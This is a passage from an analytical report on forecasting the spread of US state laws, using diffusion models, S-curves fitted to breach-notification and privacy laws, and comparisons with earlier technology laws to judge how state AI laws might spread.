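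Only about 10% to 20% of the links joined states that share a border. After accounting for distance, sharing a border made almost no difference to whether two states were linked. States were more likely to follow others with similar politics, and large, rich states had more followers and more sources. New York and California were prominent leaders, as expected, but so was Florida, which earlier rankings had placed 12th or 13th. Florida was seldom the first to adopt a policy. When it was, New York and California often did not adopt the policy at all, so the algorithm had no better candidate for the source.

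To check the network against an outside source, Desmarais and colleagues counted newspaper stories that described a law as "modeled after" a particular state's. States with more followers in the network also appeared in more of these stories. The correlation was 0.70, or about 0.50 on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of New York and California on the result.

The links could still reflect shared traits rather than influence, which is Galton's problem again, because NetInf uses only the states' adoption dates. When the researchers simulated states that acted only on their own traits, the algorithm still found links between them. California and Oregon may want the same laws, with California quicker to write them. This may not matter much to a forecaster as long as states keep adopting in the same order, but a link is weak evidence that Oregon would drop a bill if California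 repealed its law.

### How well the models predict

Berry and Berry reported only in-sample fit, meaning how well the model matched the data they had used to build it. Researchers in this field have seldom forecast adoptions that had not yet happened.

Desmarais and colleagues took five existing models of policy adoption, which covered lotteries, Indian gaming, capital punishment, restaurant smoking bans and a pool of 151 policies. They added to each model the number of a state's sources that had already adopted the policy. To test the change, they left out one row of data at a time, refitted the model on the rest and predicted the missing row. The share of correct predictions rose by one to three percentage points in four of the five models and did not improve for smoking bans.

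This is a real out-of-sample test, but an easy one. When the held-out row is New Jersey in 1970, the model has been fitted to data from 1971 and every later year, which no forecaster could have had. The test also measures only accuracy, and always predicting "no" would be 97% accurate on the lottery rows. A harder test would be to fit the model to adoptions up to a given year, publish a hazard for each remaining state, and a few years later compare the model's Brier score with that of a forecast that gave every state the same hazard.

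### State AI laws from 2017 to 2022

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, applied event history analysis to AI legislation. They used the NCSL's list of bills as of 26 August 2022, which contained 181 bills, 27 of them enacted. The state-year data start in 2017, and in the main model a state drops out of the data after its first AI law of any kind. A second model keeps every state in, so a state can adopt repeatedly.

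The models have fifteen explanatory variables, which cover the economy, education and health, party control and ideology, the legislature's professionalism, earlier AI bills and the passage of time. Two of them measure outside influence. One records whether a bordering state had adopted by the previous year, and the other records whether an ideologically similar state had.

| Factor | Association with adopting an AI law |
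| --- | --- |
| State unemployment | Negative |
| National inflation | Negative |
| State's share of the US economy | Positive, but only at the looser 10% significance level |
| Democrats control the whole government | Positive, but only at the 10% level |
| Later year | Positive |
| More earlier AI bills in the state | Positive, significant in one of the two models |
| Governor's party, legislature's ideology, Trump's vote share | None detected |
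| Adoption by a bordering state | None detected |
| Adoption by an ideologically similar state | None detected |

Parinandi and colleagues suggest that lawmakers avoid AI bills in hard times because voters might think they are neglecting jobs. The unemployment result can help rank states, but the inflation result can't, because they used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. The inflation result also rests on only about six values, from a period when many other things changed from year to year.

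A second version of the analysis used the introduction of bills as the outcome. Unemployment and inflation again had negative effects, and neighbours again had no effect. Democratic control no longer mattered, but states that had voted more heavily for Trump introduced fewer AI bills.

The second half of the study covers more than 1,700 votes by individual legislators in 32 final-passage roll calls from 2019 to 2022. Two coders sorted the bills into those that protect consumers, such as a Colorado bill on how state agencies use facial recognition, and the rest, such as a Utah law setting up an AI partnership between universities and companies. On consumer protection bills, the estimated chance of a yes vote was 99.8% for Democrats and 84% for Republicans, and conservatives were less likely to vote yes than liberals. On the other bills, neither party nor ideology made a clear difference. The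 estimates are high partly because leaders rarely schedule a final vote they expect to lose.

In some models of voting, legislators were more likely to vote yes when unemployment and inflation were high, the opposite of the pattern for adoption. Parinandi and colleagues speculate that lawmakers may like AI bills in bad economic times but put off enacting them. The conflict is also a reason to put less weight on the economic results for adoption.

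AI votes at first divided the parties less than other votes did, but by the last year they divided them more. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) also describes early AI policymaking as looking bipartisan until partisan triggers came into play. A model fitted to data from 2017–2022 may therefore understate how much party control matters now.

The study reports no out-of-sample test, and its period ends before most AI laws existed. It includes 27 enacted bills, while UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?* counts 175 AI laws among bills introduced from 2020 to 2025. The UC Davis researchers also found that nearly 400 of the 1,500 bills in the NCSL's database had nothing to do with AI, so some of the earlier study's cases may be mislabelled too. Predicting a state's first AI law has also become less useful. Jamison and Palacios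 Figueroa count AI laws fairly narrowly and still find that 38 states enacted them in 2025 alone. Few states can still be without one, so a forecaster now needs a separate table for each kind of law.

Newer work covers the later years but mostly follows bills instead of first adoptions. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, uses bills from January 2023 to October 2025 to study what leads states to introduce AI legislation. A second Brookings study, *Analyzing the passage of state level AI bills*, examines what helps those bills pass. *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, a Georgia Tech dissertation, found only limited reuse of text between states from one session to the next, which is consistent with weak influence between neighbours.

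The frontier developer laws passed since 2022 seem to fit the study's tentative findings better than they fit diffusion between neighboring states. California, New York and Illinois all have large economies and Democratic governments, and none of them borders another. They are also among the five most innovative states in a general ranking that Desmarais and colleagues cite. The other two, New Jersey and Oregon, are therefore reasonable candidates for the next law. But it is easy to find a pattern in three cases after the fact, and Gray showed that states that lead in one field often lag in another.

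### When the coefficients change

Mallinson and Jansa tested how much a model's results depend on when the researcher stops collecting data. They took 83 policies that at least 42 states had eventually adopted, fitted a model to the first few adoptions of each, and refitted it after each year that added more. The estimated effect of neighbours swung widely until about 20 states had adopted. For five policies, the early estimates were around −100 on a scale where 2 or 3 is a strong effect. Mallinson and Jansa have reviewed papers for journals that used as few as 8 to 12 adoptions. Parinandi and colleagues had at most 27 first adoptions to estimate the effects of fifteen variables, and there have been only three adoptions of frontier developer laws.

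More data did not always give a clearer answer. The neighbour effect was statistically significant at any point for only 22 of the 83 policies, and for some of those it gained and lost significance as more states adopted the policy. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes during trials, it was insignificant at 30 adopters, then significant, insignificant again at 40 and significant at 48. Similarly, an early study co-written by Mallinson found that medical marijuana laws spread between ideologically similar states, but the effect disappeared when he and his co-author added later adoptions.

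Early and late adopters probably act for different reasons. The first states tend to have money, staff and wide contacts, while the last may adopt a law only once it has become normal. A model fitted to the first ten adopters may therefore predict the other forty poorly.

Evidence from lotteries partly supports the method. With data up to 2013, when 44 states had a lottery, Mallinson and Jansa found that the neighbour effect stayed significant from the second refit onwards, though it shrank as more states adopted lotteries. Lutter, in *The adoption of lotteries in the United States, 1964–2007*, also found that regional competition mattered. But residents can drive across a border to buy a lottery ticket, which gives their home state a direct reason to respond. That reason doesn't apply to chatbots, which people can use without leaving their state.

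Statistical significance also matters less to a forecaster than to someone testing a theory. A result that moves from just inside the usual threshold to just outside it barely changes the predicted hazard. A change in the coefficient itself affects the forecast more. In the invented example above, halving the neighbour coefficient from 2.0 to 1.0 cuts the three-year chance of adoption from 45% to 33%.

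Better statistical methods can fix some of these problems. Time terms keep a general trend from being mistaken for influence between states. Cure models drop the assumption that every state will eventually adopt and estimate which ones never will. They could suit AI laws that appeal to only one party. An interstate health care compact, for example, had attracted only four states, all conservative, when researchers studied it. But a state that the model predicts will never adopt can still do so if its politics change, and Mallinson and Jansa warn that all these methods remain sensitive to an incomplete record. They still consider AI policy worth studying throughout its spread, provided that nobody presents early results as general rules.

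Coefficients estimated from one policy may be of little use for predicting another. Church membership helped predict which states adopted lotteries, but it probably doesn't help predict which will adopt frontier AI laws. Multilevel models offer a compromise called partial pooling, which starts from the average effect across many policies and moves away from it as evidence about the new policy builds up.

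In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose Democratic control has an average coefficient of 0.6 across past technology laws, and the effect typically varies by about 0.5 from one law to another. Three adoptions of an AI law give an estimate of 2.0, with a standard error of 1.5. Weighting each figure by one over its squared uncertainty gives a combined estimate of 0.74, so the forecaster should stay close to the historical average. If the estimate is still 2.0 after twenty adoptions but the standard error has fallen to 0.4, the combined estimate rises to 1.45 because the AI law's own data now get most of the weight.

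## How fast adoption runs: S-curves tested on data breach and privacy laws

A hazard model needs data on every state. Someone who only wants to know how many states will have a law by a given date can instead extend the curve of past adoptions. The usual choice is the logistic curve, or S-curve:

*N*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + exp(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

- *N*(*t*) is the number of states that have the law at time *t*.
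- *K* is the ceiling, the number of states that will ever adopt it.
- *r* is the growth rate. While few states have the law, the total multiplies by e^*r* each year, so an *r* of 0.7 doubles it.
- *t*₀ is the midpoint, when half of *K* have adopted and adoption is fastest.

This is Gray's equation in continuous time, with her ceiling *L* equal to *K*/50 and *r* equal to *bL*. Rearranging it gives a straight line:

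ln(*N* / (*K* − *N*)) = *r*(*t* − *t*₀)

After choosing a value for *K*, a forecaster can calculate the left-hand side for each past year and estimate *r* as the slope of an ordinary regression of those values on the year.

Early counts contain very little information about *K*, because the curve is almost purely exponential while *N* is small, whatever its ceiling. Suppose one state has a law in year 0 and *r* is 0.7. After two years, about four states have the law whether the ceiling is 20 or 50. After three years, the total is six with a ceiling of 20 and seven with a ceiling of 50. After eight years, the totals are 19 and 42.

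The growth rate is hardly easier to estimate, because states come in whole numbers. If the total goes from one to two in a year and *K* is 50, *r* is 0.71, and the law reaches 25 states about five and a half years after the first adoption. If one more state adopts the law that year, bringing the total to three, *r* is 1.14 and the law reaches 25 states in less than three and a half years.

### Breach notification laws, 2002 to 2018

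Breach notification laws are a good test because every state has now passed one. The last was Alabama in 2018, sixteen years after California, as Dempsey notes in *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource*. Congress never passed a general breach law that could have cut state adoption short.

The table below dates each state by the year it enacted its first such law for businesses. Most of the dates come from Hamilton (2025), who lists the original statutes. Consumer Reports' *Notice of Security Breach State Laws* (2007) corrects a few of them. Hamilton puts Colorado's law in 2018, for example, but it was in force by September 2006. Indiana and Oklahoma began with laws that covered only state agencies, so the table uses the year each extended the duty to businesses.

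| Year | New laws | Total | Share of remaining states that adopted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 2003–2004 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 2005 | 21 | 22 | 43% |
| 2006 | 12 | 34 | 43% |
| 2007 | 4 | 38 | 25% |
| 2008 | 6 | 44 | 50% |
| 2009 | 1 | 45 | 17% |
| 2010 | 1 | 46 | 20% |
| 2011–2013 | 0 | 46 | 0% |
| 2014 | 1 | 47 | 25% |
| 2015–2016 | 0 | 47 | 0% |
| 2017 | 1 | 48 | 33% |
| 2018 | 2 | 50 | 100% |

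For two years no other state followed California. In February 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that collected and sold personal data, revealed that outsiders had obtained records it held. Arkansas passed a law modelled on California's in March, according to *Data Privacy and Breach Reporting*, and twenty more states had acted by the end of the year. Some of them responded narrowly to the ChoicePoint incident. For example, the laws that Georgia and Maine passed that year covered only data brokers such as ChoicePoint.

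California's law helped cause what looks like the shared shock described earlier. No other state at the time required companies to tell people about a leak, and ChoicePoint based its first estimate of the number of people affected on leaks since that law took effect. The first adoption therefore helped produce the news that prompted the others, a kind of influence that no map of neighbours or allies would show.

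The last column of the table fits an S-curve poorly. Under the logistic formula, the share of remaining states that act in a given year rises in proportion to the number that already have the law. But the share was 43% in both 2005, which began with one adopter, and 2006, which began with 22.

Six states still had no data breach law at the end of 2008, and it took ten years for all of them to pass one. Missouri went first, followed by Mississippi, Kentucky, New Mexico, and then Alabama and South Dakota. From 2011 to 2016, a state without a law had, on average, about a 5% chance of passing one each year, roughly a ninth of the rate in 2005 and 2006.

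The choice of dates can hide all of this. In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) generally use the year a law took effect, but for a few states they use the year of a later version. Their dates give only 10 new laws in 2005, 14 in 2006 and 8 in 2007, which looks much more like a textbook S-curve. Enactment dates are better for forecasting when legislatures will act. Vaaler and Greenwood also found no overall fall in data breaches after the laws, so the laws can't have spread to all 50 states because of proof that they prevented breaches.

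### What a forecaster could have said at the time

Anyone who had the counts could have used three simple methods. The first fits the curve with *K* = 50 to every year since 2002. The second runs it through only the last two counts, on the theory that the recent past matters most. The third drops the curve and assumes that the same share of the remaining states will act each year as did last year.

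| Forecast made at the end of | Curve, all years | Curve, last two counts | Last year's rate | Actual total a year later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 22 |
| 2005 | 22 | 48 | 34 | 34 |
| 2006 | 42 | 43 | 41 | 38 |

At the end of 2004 the record consisted of three yearly totals of one law, California's, and every method predicted no new laws. A more careful forecaster might have considered that the other 49 states had each gone two years without acting. If each state's chance of adopting a law in a given year were above 3%, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no adoptions in those 98 state-years. Even at 3%, she should have expected only one or two new laws in 2005, and there were 21. She might have correctly reasoned that California's law would sooner or later bring a large breach to light and set off a rush of new laws, but she could not have inferred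 this from the counts.

A year later, the same curve predicted either no growth or near-saturation, depending on how many years of data went into the fit. The forecast based on the previous year's rate was exactly right, but any further success from relying on it would have been luck.

By the end of 2006, it was obvious to people who followed the subject that more states would pass breach notification laws. *Data Privacy and Breach Reporting* counted 36 states with such laws that October and expected more. Proskauer's *Michigan and Washington, D.C. Become the Latest To Pass Security Breach Notification* (2007) counted 35 in January. One extra state in such counts is probably Oklahoma, whose law covered only state agencies. The three methods now gave nearly the same forecast, and all three forecasts were too high.

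The forecasts did worse over longer periods. An S-curve fitted to the last two counts predicted 47 states by the end of 2008 and, after rounding, all 50 by 2010. The actual totals were 44 and 46, and the fiftieth state passed its law eight years later than the curve predicted. Assuming that states would keep adopting at the previous year's rate gave 45 and 48, which was closer but still didn't account for how slowly the last states adopted.

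All of this assumes a ceiling of *K* = 50, but in 2006 nobody knew that all 50 states would eventually adopt. Estimating the ceiling from the data would have put it too low. The only logistic curve that passes exactly through the counts of 1, 22 and 34 levels off at 34, so a forecaster using it would have concluded that the spread was over when 16 states had yet to adopt.

### Comprehensive privacy laws, 2018 to 2026

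A comprehensive privacy law is a broad consumer privacy statute that isn't limited to one industry. California passed the first in 2018. Francis (2025), in *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, lists 19 states with such laws by the end of 2024. The list excludes Florida because most of its 2023 law applies only to companies that have more than $1 billion in revenue and meet a further test, such as running a large app store. Privacy World's *Vermont Data Privacy and Online Surveillance Act* (2026) counts 20 laws at the start of 2026, apparently because it includes Florida.

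With *K* = 50, the regression on the four year-end totals from 2021 to 2024 gives an *r* of 0.78 and a midpoint in August 2025. The last column shows the resulting curve.

| End of year | New laws | Total | Curve fitted to 2021–2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2020 | 0 | 1 | |
| 2021 | 2 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 2022 | 2 | 5 | 5.8 |
| 2023 | 7 | 12 | 11.1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 19 | 19.2 |
| 2025 | 0 | 19 | 28.8 |
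| 2026 (to early December) | 4 | 23 | 37.4 |

The curve fits well up to 2024. The line explains 99% of the variance in the transformed totals, and the curve is always off by less than one state. It then predicted about ten new laws for 2025, but there were none. The curve was ten states too high at the end of 2025 and is now about fourteen too high.

The forecast also depended on choices that the finished chart doesn't show. Counting Florida raises it by nearly two states in each year. Starting the fit in 2018, which adds the three years when California was the only state counted, lowers it to 23 states for 2025 and 31 for 2026. That forecast is better, but any reason to choose the 2018 start in advance would probably also have favored the worst of the breach law fits.

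The pause ended when Oklahoma and Alabama became the 20th and 21st states to enact a consumer privacy law, in March and April 2026 (Perkins Coie, *Oklahoma and Alabama Headline a Busy Spring for Privacy Legislation*, 2026). Louisiana followed, and Vermont's governor signed the 23rd law on 16 June (LaCasse, *Vermont becomes 23rd state to enact consumer privacy law*). The total was still 23 in mid-November, when the technology trade association CCIA (2026) published its yearly survey.

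Massachusetts could become the 24th state with such a law. Its Senate passed a bill by 40 votes to 0 in September 2025, and its House passed a different version by 146 to 0 in June 2026, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act establishing the Massachusetts data privacy act* (2025). A committee from both chambers then had to agree on one text. EPIC's *Mass. Privacy Bill With Private Right of Action Passes House Unanimously* (2026) quotes an advocate who expected this could take until the end of the year.

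### Why no state passed one in 2025

Chance alone is unlikely to explain why no state adopted a law in 2025. In 2023 and 2024, about 17% of the remaining states adopted one each year. If each of the 31 states left in 2025 had an independent 17% chance of adopting a law, the probability of no adoptions would have been about 0.3%. So either the rate had fallen or the states were not moving independently. Francis fairly warns that the numbers may be too small to explain why a given number of bills pass, but a drop from seven to zero needs some common cause.

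More legislatures met in 2025 than in 2024, because four states have no regular session in even-numbered years, so the legislative calendar does not explain the 2025 shortfall. It does help explain the recovery in 2026, because some of the laws missing in 2025 came a year late. Francis names six states that came close in 2025: Alabama, Georgia, Massachusetts, Oklahoma, Vermont and West Virginia. Three of them enacted laws in 2026. Oklahoma and Vermont enacted bills that their senates had passed in 2025, and Alabama, where the House had passed a bill, also enacted a law. Only one of the other 25 states without a law did so in 2026.

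Party control doesn't explain much either. The first 19 adopters include Texas and Tennessee as well as California and Connecticut, and three of the four new ones (Oklahoma, Alabama and Louisiana) are Republican states. A forecaster who had ruled out Republican states at the end of 2024 would have missed those three. Privacy laws therefore look like an exception to the party effect that DellaVigna and Kim found.

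Industry opposition is a better-supported explanation, at least for some states. The usual dispute is over a private right of action, which lets individuals sue companies that break the law. Francis reports that a privacy bill in Washington State failed repeatedly, largely because of that dispute, though it became the model for nearly every state after California. In 2025 Maine, Massachusetts and Vermont all considered bills stricter than most states' laws. None of the four laws of 2026 lets individuals sue, according to Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), but the Massachusetts House version of that state's bill would. In July, trade groups sent CCIA's *Comments on the Committee of Conference on the Disagreeing Votes* (2026) to the negotiators working on the final Massachusetts text. In *Lawmakers should finish what they started*, the ACLU of Massachusetts accuses technology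 companies of lobbying to weaken that text.

But Francis cites reports that industry lobbyists also promoted the milder Washington model to other states, which would have sped up adoption in 2023 and 2024. And a fight over strict bills can't explain why Oklahoma took an extra year to pass a law that follows the familiar, business-friendly pattern.

Nobody seems to have shown that a particular privacy bill died because its sponsor or committee was occupied with AI, so the popular theory that lawmakers' attention moved from privacy to AI and children's safety is still a conjecture. Arkansas, Nebraska and Vermont did pass laws on children's data or on the design of services for children in 2025, and the large number of AI bills is well documented. Francis doubts that privacy had slipped down the agenda, since nine states amended their privacy laws that year. That is weak evidence, because those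 nine already had laws and the question is what happened in the states without them. The six near misses are a better reason for doubt.

Francis also suggests that the states most eager to pass a law may have already done so. The spread of breach laws ended that way, with a few states adopting late. The evidence for privacy laws is mixed. In 2026, 13% of the remaining states adopted one, a smaller share than in 2023 or 2024 but still too many to suggest that willing states had run out. LexisNexis' *Consumer privacy remains focus for state legislators* reports that the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, instead sees momentum at an all-time high. If momentum means new adopters, four new laws in a year, after seven in each of 2023 and 2024, don't support that view.

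### A lower ceiling

The failed forecast assumed that every state would eventually adopt, which is the obvious thing to criticize. The next table repeats the regression on the same four totals with different ceilings on the number of adopting states.

| Ceiling *K* | Growth rate *r* | Forecast, end of 2025 | Forecast, end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1.55 | 20 | 20 |
| 25 | 1.07 | 22 | 24 |
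| 30 | 0.94 | 24 | 27 |
| 40 | 0.83 | 27 | 33 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 29 | 37 |
| Actual | | 19 | 23 |

A ceiling of 25 would have forecast well, with an error of only one state for 2026. But at the end of 2024 there was almost no reason in the data to choose it, because the line explains 98% or 99% of the variance at every ceiling from 25 to 50. A forecaster would have needed some other basis for choosing 25, such as a judgement about how many states would ever accept such a law. A similarly cautious ceiling would have been badly wrong for breach notification.

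The ceiling of 25 reflects two slow years and doesn't mean that the remaining states will never pass laws. If Massachusetts and two other states do, the total will exceed 25.

Changing *K* also can't make a logistic curve stop and restart, so no ceiling produces zero new laws followed by four. Every 2025 forecast in the table is too high, even the one with a ceiling of 20. Averaging over several ceilings would have widened the forecast range but still missed the actual number.

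### Wider ranges

Regression software can calculate a range for the *K* = 50 forecast. The 80% range is 23 to 34 states for the end of 2025 and 32 to 42 for 2026, and both miss the true figure. The 95% range for 2025, 17 to 39, contains the true figure of 19, but only because it extends to totals that were already impossible. The 95% range for 2026, 24 to 45, misses by one state.

These ranges are too narrow because the software treats the curve's shape and ceiling as known and estimates the remaining error from four data points. It also treats each year's error as unrelated to the last, even though an unexpectedly high or low count in one year shifts the running total in every later year.

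A cruder method gives more realistic ranges. From 2021 to 2024, the shares of remaining states that adopted a law each year were 4%, 4%, 16% and 18%. The method treats 2025 as equally likely to resemble any of those years and gives each of the 31 remaining states that year's probability of adopting. This produces a 14% chance of no new law in 2025 and about an 87% chance that the year-end total is between 19 and 25. Repeating the draw for 2026 gives an 80% range of about 21 to 30 for the end of that year. The actual totals, 19 for 2025 and 23 for 2026, fall within these ranges.

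That success deserves some suspicion because it is easy to pick a method that works once the answer is known. The method would have failed completely at the end of 2004, when the only past shares for breach laws were 2% and zero. To allow for another event like the ChoicePoint breach, a forecaster has to use data from other laws that spread in a burst, as breach notification did in 2005 and mothers' aid did in 1913.

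She could do this by giving a small probability, say 5%, to a year in which 43% of the remaining states act. For privacy laws in 2025, this would barely have changed the most likely outcomes, and the range from 19 to 25 states would still have had an 82% chance of containing the result. The top of a 95% range would have risen from 28 states to 32. The 5% is a guess, but leaving it out means assuming that such a year has no chance of happening.

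The two methods now disagree about 2027 as well. The curve with *K* = 50, refitted to the totals from 2021 to 2026, gives 33 states by the end of 2027. That would take ten new laws in 2027, more than states have ever passed in one year. Resampling the yearly shares from the same six years, without allowing for a burst, gives an 88% chance of a total between 23 and 28 and a 28% chance of no new law. The low end deserves slightly less weight because a Massachusetts bill is pending.

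## Which past laws are a fair comparison for AI

Seven years after California passed the first breach notification law, 45 states had one. Biometric privacy laws, which limit how companies collect fingerprints and face scans, spread more slowly, and only two states had one seven years after Illinois passed the first. California passed the first frontier developer law in 2025. About 45 states would have one by 2032 if these laws spread as breach notification laws did, but only about two if they spread as biometric privacy laws did.

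Philosophers and statisticians call the problem of choosing comparable cases the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the new one, and every new case belongs to many such sets. California's SB 53, for example, is a technology law, a safety law, a California law and a law that binds only a few large companies. Each of these sets has its own base rate, so a forecaster has to choose one before calculating a forecast.

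Averaging several precedents is safer than relying on one. After seven years, 45 states had laws on breach notification, 26 on insurance data security, 19 on comprehensive privacy, 7 on cybersecurity safe harbours and 2 on biometrics. The average is about 20 states, but the counts vary widely, and a different choice of five laws would give a different average.

Early adoption counts don't show which past laws are a fair comparison either. Breach notification laws eventually reached every state, but only one state had one by the end of the year after the first adoption. At the same stage, two states had biometric privacy laws and two had security laws for connected devices, but both types of law later stalled.

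### The laws that people forget

After California passed its connected-device law in 2018, an article on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' commentary, suggested that other states might soon follow and compared the likely result to the breach notification laws of all 50 states. Bloomberg Law's *Connected Device Makers Face California, Oregon Security Laws* (2019) reported that lawyers still expected more states to act. By November 2019, Oregon had followed California, but eight other states had considered similar bills and passed none, according to Akin Gump's *State Lawmakers Go After IoT Security Risks* (2019).

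Breach notification was the obvious comparison because it had spread. A law that stops at two states is easier to forget than one in all 50, which produces compliance guides, maps and court cases. This creates selection bias, because whether a forecaster notices a law depends on the outcome she is trying to predict. Suppose 5 of 20 technology laws spread from their first state to most states, a base rate of 25%. A commentator who remembers all 5 but only 3 of the 15 that didn't spread will put the rate at 5 in 8, or 63%.

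Research samples can have the same problem. Mallinson and Jansa had good reason to study only policies that nearly every state adopted, but their sample can't be used to estimate how often laws spread, because every policy in it did.

### Five more precedents

The Insurance Data Security Model Law requires insurers to run a security programme and report incidents to their regulator. Its text came largely from cybersecurity rules that New York's financial regulator introduced in March 2017. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of state insurance regulators, had already tried three times to draft a model law without reaching consensus, according to *NAIC Cybersecurity Panel Asked to Consider Using New York Rule* (Harman, 2017). New York's superintendent then urged the NAIC to use her state's rule. Earlier drafts had focused on a uniform duty to tell consumers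 about breaches, and the new draft also moved away from this, according to *NAIC Proposed Insurance Data Security Model Law Explained*. The NAIC adopted the model in October 2017, according to National Law Review's *NAIC Adopts Insurance Data Security Model Law* (2017).

South Carolina, whose insurance director had chaired the drafting panel, became the first adopter in 2018 (date from Continuum GRC's *Growing Number of States Passing Insurance Data Security Laws*, 2019). The law firm Faegre Drinker counted 18 adopters in August 2021, and a later National Law Review list has 26, including Alabama, Mississippi, Connecticut and Illinois. Their versions may differ considerably, since NAIC's *Implementation of Model Act #668* (2026) notes that its map can include states that haven't enacted every element of the model.

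The commissioners had a strong reason to act. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, NAIC staff warned in December 2017 that large breaches at Equifax and Uber might lead Congress to override the model law. The US Treasury had also recommended that all 50 states adopt it by 2022, but not all did. Industry enthusiasm probably doesn't explain the law's spread, since JD Supra reported early scepticism from industry organisations.

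Safe-harbour laws have spread more slowly, although they require less of companies. They protect a business from some lawsuits after a breach if it was following a recognised security framework. *Carrot Beats Stick* (Curtiss, 2026) traces the first one, passed by Ohio in 2018, to a 2012 breach at the insurer Nationwide. During the settlement talks, nobody could say what "reasonable security" meant. Ohio's attorney general then asked a group of experts for an answer, and they proposed rewarding good security instead of punishing bad security. The law is voluntary and sets no minimum standard (IAPP, *Ohio's Data Protection Act*).

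Utah and Connecticut followed Ohio in 2021, Iowa, Oklahoma and Tennessee in 2023, and Texas in 2025. Governors in Florida and West Virginia vetoed bills in 2024, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024). Counting Ohio, seven states passed laws in seven years. Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) lists nine because it includes Nebraska and Nevada. Under that broader definition, Ohio was not the first state, since Nevada's law dates from 2010.

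As of 2019, only California and Oregon had passed laws requiring makers of connected devices, such as smart light bulbs, to build in "reasonable" security features, though other states may have done so since. Most of the bills that failed elsewhere that year followed California's text, so a lack of model language doesn't explain why they failed. One possible reason is that manufacturers who redesign a product for California may sell the same version everywhere, which gives other states much of the benefit without a law of their own. Frontier developer laws could fail to spread for the same reason, because the same few companies have to comply whichever state acts. Breach notification laws are different if companies notify only the residents of states that require it, because each state then needs its own law to get the benefit.

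Biometric privacy laws have met more open resistance. The Illinois House passed its bill unanimously and without discussion in 2008 (Hartzog, *BIPA*). The law lets people sue companies that collect their data without consent. Texas in 2009 and Washington in 2017 passed laws that only their attorneys general can enforce. By 2017, legislators in five other states had introduced bills, according to the law firm Locke Lord (2017).

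In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people could sue under the state's biometric privacy law without showing harm beyond the violation itself. By 2023 there had been more than 2,000 lawsuits, and Facebook had settled one for $650 million, according to CyberScoop's *Illinois’ biometric privacy law provides blueprint*. In 2023 legislators introduced 17 biometric bills in 12 states. Eleven of the bills followed a model from the ACLU, a civil liberties group. Trade groups testified against Maryland's bill. In 2024 the law firm Steptoe still listed only Illinois, Texas and Washington as having laws specifically on companies' use of biometrics.

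Fear of lawsuits probably explains much of the resistance since 2019. It explains the earlier years less well, because only two states followed Illinois in the decade before the ruling, even though states could have left out the right to sue. Venable's *Biometric Data in Focus* (2026) describes how Colorado and Louisiana regulated the same data through consent rules in their comprehensive privacy laws. A forecaster who counts only stand-alone laws would conclude that the Illinois law failed to spread, although much of its content did.

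Autonomous vehicle laws reached more states than any of these, but in a looser sense, because the laws differed from state to state. Nevada passed the first in 2011. In *The Future of AI Is in the States*, Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues used the NCSL's database of such laws from 2010 to 2023 to record which of six subjects each state had covered: commercial use, insurance and liability, licensing and registration, operator requirements, testing, and the privacy of vehicle data. The study describes these differences but doesn't test whether states influenced one another.

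Its chart shows 40 states with a law on at least one of six subjects. Only California covered all six, and the 40 states averaged fewer than three. Eighteen states had authorised testing on public roads, but only five had addressed privacy. Mallinson and colleagues suggest that privacy rules may take more time and expertise than many states can spare.

Two states could cover the same subject and still do opposite things. California restricts the use of wireless devices by people operating autonomous vehicles, while Florida exempts them from its usual ban. Some entries have little to do with self-driving. Indiana's only entry seems to be a change to truck and fuel taxes. The count of 40 therefore shows that the subject reached most legislatures, but not that 40 states passed similar laws.

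### Does any feature explain the difference?

The table compares the five laws on seven features. The entries on cost and industry support are rough judgements.

| Feature | Autonomous vehicles | Insurance data security | Safe harbour | Biometric privacy | Connected devices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States at latest count | 40 (2023) | 26 (2025) | 7 (2026) | 3 (2024) | 2 (2019) |
| Visible harm beforehand | Little | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
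| Cost to industry | Mixed | High | None unless a company opts in | High in Illinois | Moderate |
| Industry support | Partial | Doubtful at first | Yes | Opposed | Unclear |
| Private lawsuits | Not a main feature | No new right to sue | Limits them | Illinois only | Oregon only |
| Ready template | No common one | NAIC model | Ohio's law | Illinois's law, later the ACLU's model | California's law |
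| Professional body promoting it | None identified | NAIC | None identified | None, though the ACLU campaigned | None identified |
| Federal action | Guidance | Threat to override states | Lighter penalties in health care | No biometric law | 2020 law on government purchases |

None of the seven separates the two widely adopted laws from the three that stalled. All three stalled laws followed visible harm and had a template. Private lawsuits come closest, since neither widely adopted law depended on them and both biometric and connected-device laws allowed them in one state. But safe-harbour laws, which protect companies from lawsuits, still reached only seven states. Leaving out a right to sue may make a law easier to pass without being enough to make it spread.

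The NAIC gave the insurance law an advocate inside every state government, but the law also faced a federal deadline. One case isn't enough to tell which of the two mattered. Autonomous vehicle laws spread without either.

One feature missing from the table does separate the five, which is whether states already had an agency overseeing the field. They had agencies that supervised insurers and registered vehicles, but usually none that oversaw fingerprint scanners or smart light bulbs. An agency can draft a bill, testify for it and enforce it, so having one could help a law spread. But searching through enough features can turn up a pattern like this by chance, and breach notification laws reached all 50 states without a specialist agency behind them.

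Chance alone could easily produce such a pattern. A yes-or-no feature that has nothing to do with adoption, and is as likely to be present as absent, has a 1 in 16 chance of perfectly separating the two widely adopted laws from the other three. With seven independent features of this kind, the chance that at least one does so is about 36%.

### The argument from precedent

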